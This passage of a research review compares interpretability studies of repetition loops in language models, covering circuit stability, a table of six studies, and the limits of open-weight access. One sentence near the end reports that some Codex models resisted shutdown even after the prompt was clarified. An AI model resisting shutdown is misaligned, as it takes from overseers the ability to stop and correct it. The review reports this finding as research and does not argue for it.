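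Researchers disagree about how much having multiple mechanisms matters in larger models. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that their circuits for common tokens also worked on rare tokens, and vice versa. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most of the circuits were enough for at least 99% of circuit performance. To check their methods, the researchers trained small transformers to copy after one cue and answer from memory after another, and the methods correctly found two different mechanisms.

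*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. Its circuits changed when the analyst made different but equally defensible choices. They were still more stable than random circuits of the same size, with an instability of 0.27 against 0.42, so the search was finding something real. But the circuits' functions agreed hardly better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Differences between circuits may therefore be superficial in one setting and real in another, so researchers have to test each case.

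*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) finds that differently worded prompts for the same task tend to activate different circuits, and concludes that a single circuit that controls a behaviour in every wording may be hard to find. If this applies to loops, an edit that works only on the original wording may still be a real discovery, affecting one of several circuits that can produce the loop. There is little direct evidence either way. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) also found unstable circuits, but it tested only tasks with clear-cut answers and warns that open-ended text may behave differently.

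Someone who only wants fewer loops doesn't need a unique explanation of them. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that physicists successfully use two formulations of mechanics that describe the world differently but predict the same results. But uniqueness matters for the claim that natural loops and requested copying have different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite Mahaut and Franzon's result as genuine specialization, although it hasn't passed the test they apply to their own circuits. That test would check whether the heads that matter in natural loops can also sustain the loops that copying prompts produce.

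### How the studies of loops measure up

The table applies the tests to six studies. "Turning down" includes weakening or removing parts.

| Study | Turning parts down | Turning parts up | Random control | New prompts | Same parts in different loops | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Yin and colleagues (heads) | ends runaway repetition, but halving isn't enough | not tested | none | yes | not reported | repetition seen in five |
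| Mahaut and Franzon (heads) | not tested | not tested | no intervention | no intervention | depends on the kind of prompt | three sizes of Pythia, with differences |
| Hiraoka and Inui (neurons) | ends a minority of loops | starts loops | yes, but not matched for activity | yes | same layers with more texts | four, weaker in a fifth |
| Yao and colleagues (features) | helps on list questions | adds repetition | weak, and only for turning up | no | 1 of 26 features shared by all question sets | three |
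| *Qwen-Scope* (features) | reduces repetition | adds repetition | for recordings only | unclear | shared with requested copying | Qwen models |
| Lazaridis and colleagues (weight edits) | 74% fewer loops on new prompts | not tested | passed in some models | yes | little overlap | four Gemma models, weaker evidence elsewhere |

The table has no column for predictions made in advance because it would be nearly empty. Lazaridis and colleagues come closest to making such predictions, since they settled on their edits before testing them on new prompts. They committed to particular neurons but did not predict how many loops would disappear or on which subjects.

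The studies also have different weaknesses, so their successes can't simply be added together. Hiraoka and Inui showed effects in both directions, but most loops continued when they switched off the neurons they studied. Lazaridis and colleagues had the best controls and found the least agreement between loops. None of the six studies isolated a circuit and showed that it could sustain a spontaneous loop while the rest of the network received signals from non-looping text. Researchers could adapt Bayat Makou and colleagues' procedure to test this by replacing the earlier cycles of a loop with varied text of the same length.

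Failing a test doesn't always count against a mechanism. A part can contribute fully to a loop and still look unnecessary, because backup heads take over when it is removed. And if several routes lead into a loop, examples should show low agreement. Researchers would then have to show that the same few routes recur, which takes dozens of loops per model, more than the six that Lazaridis and colleagues compared.

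### The limit to open models

Researchers need access to a model's weights to ablate a head or edit a neuron, so the internal evidence on loops comes from open models. The largest model in which these studies tried to stop loops by changing internal parts has 31 billion parameters. With commercial models, outside researchers have mostly had to count loops in the output. The DeepMind team had the same problem with shutdown resistance. Others found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still resisted shutdown after the prompt had been clarified, but the team couldn't investigate the cause because the models are closed.

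Developers don't face this barrier with their own models. Anthropic has experimented on the internals of a leading model by steering Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the Qwen team have studied repetition in models they built. A developer could also run the tests in the table on its own closed model, starting with whether the model's loops depend on copying heads.

Until someone does, some findings are safer to extend to such models than others. Any standard transformer, whatever its size, has to use attention to copy earlier text. The finding that neuron 3513 in layer 10 helps to sustain a loop applies only to Gemma 4 E2B. Most of what researchers would like to know is neither so general nor so specific, including whether larger models suppress copying better or only get stuck in less obvious ways.
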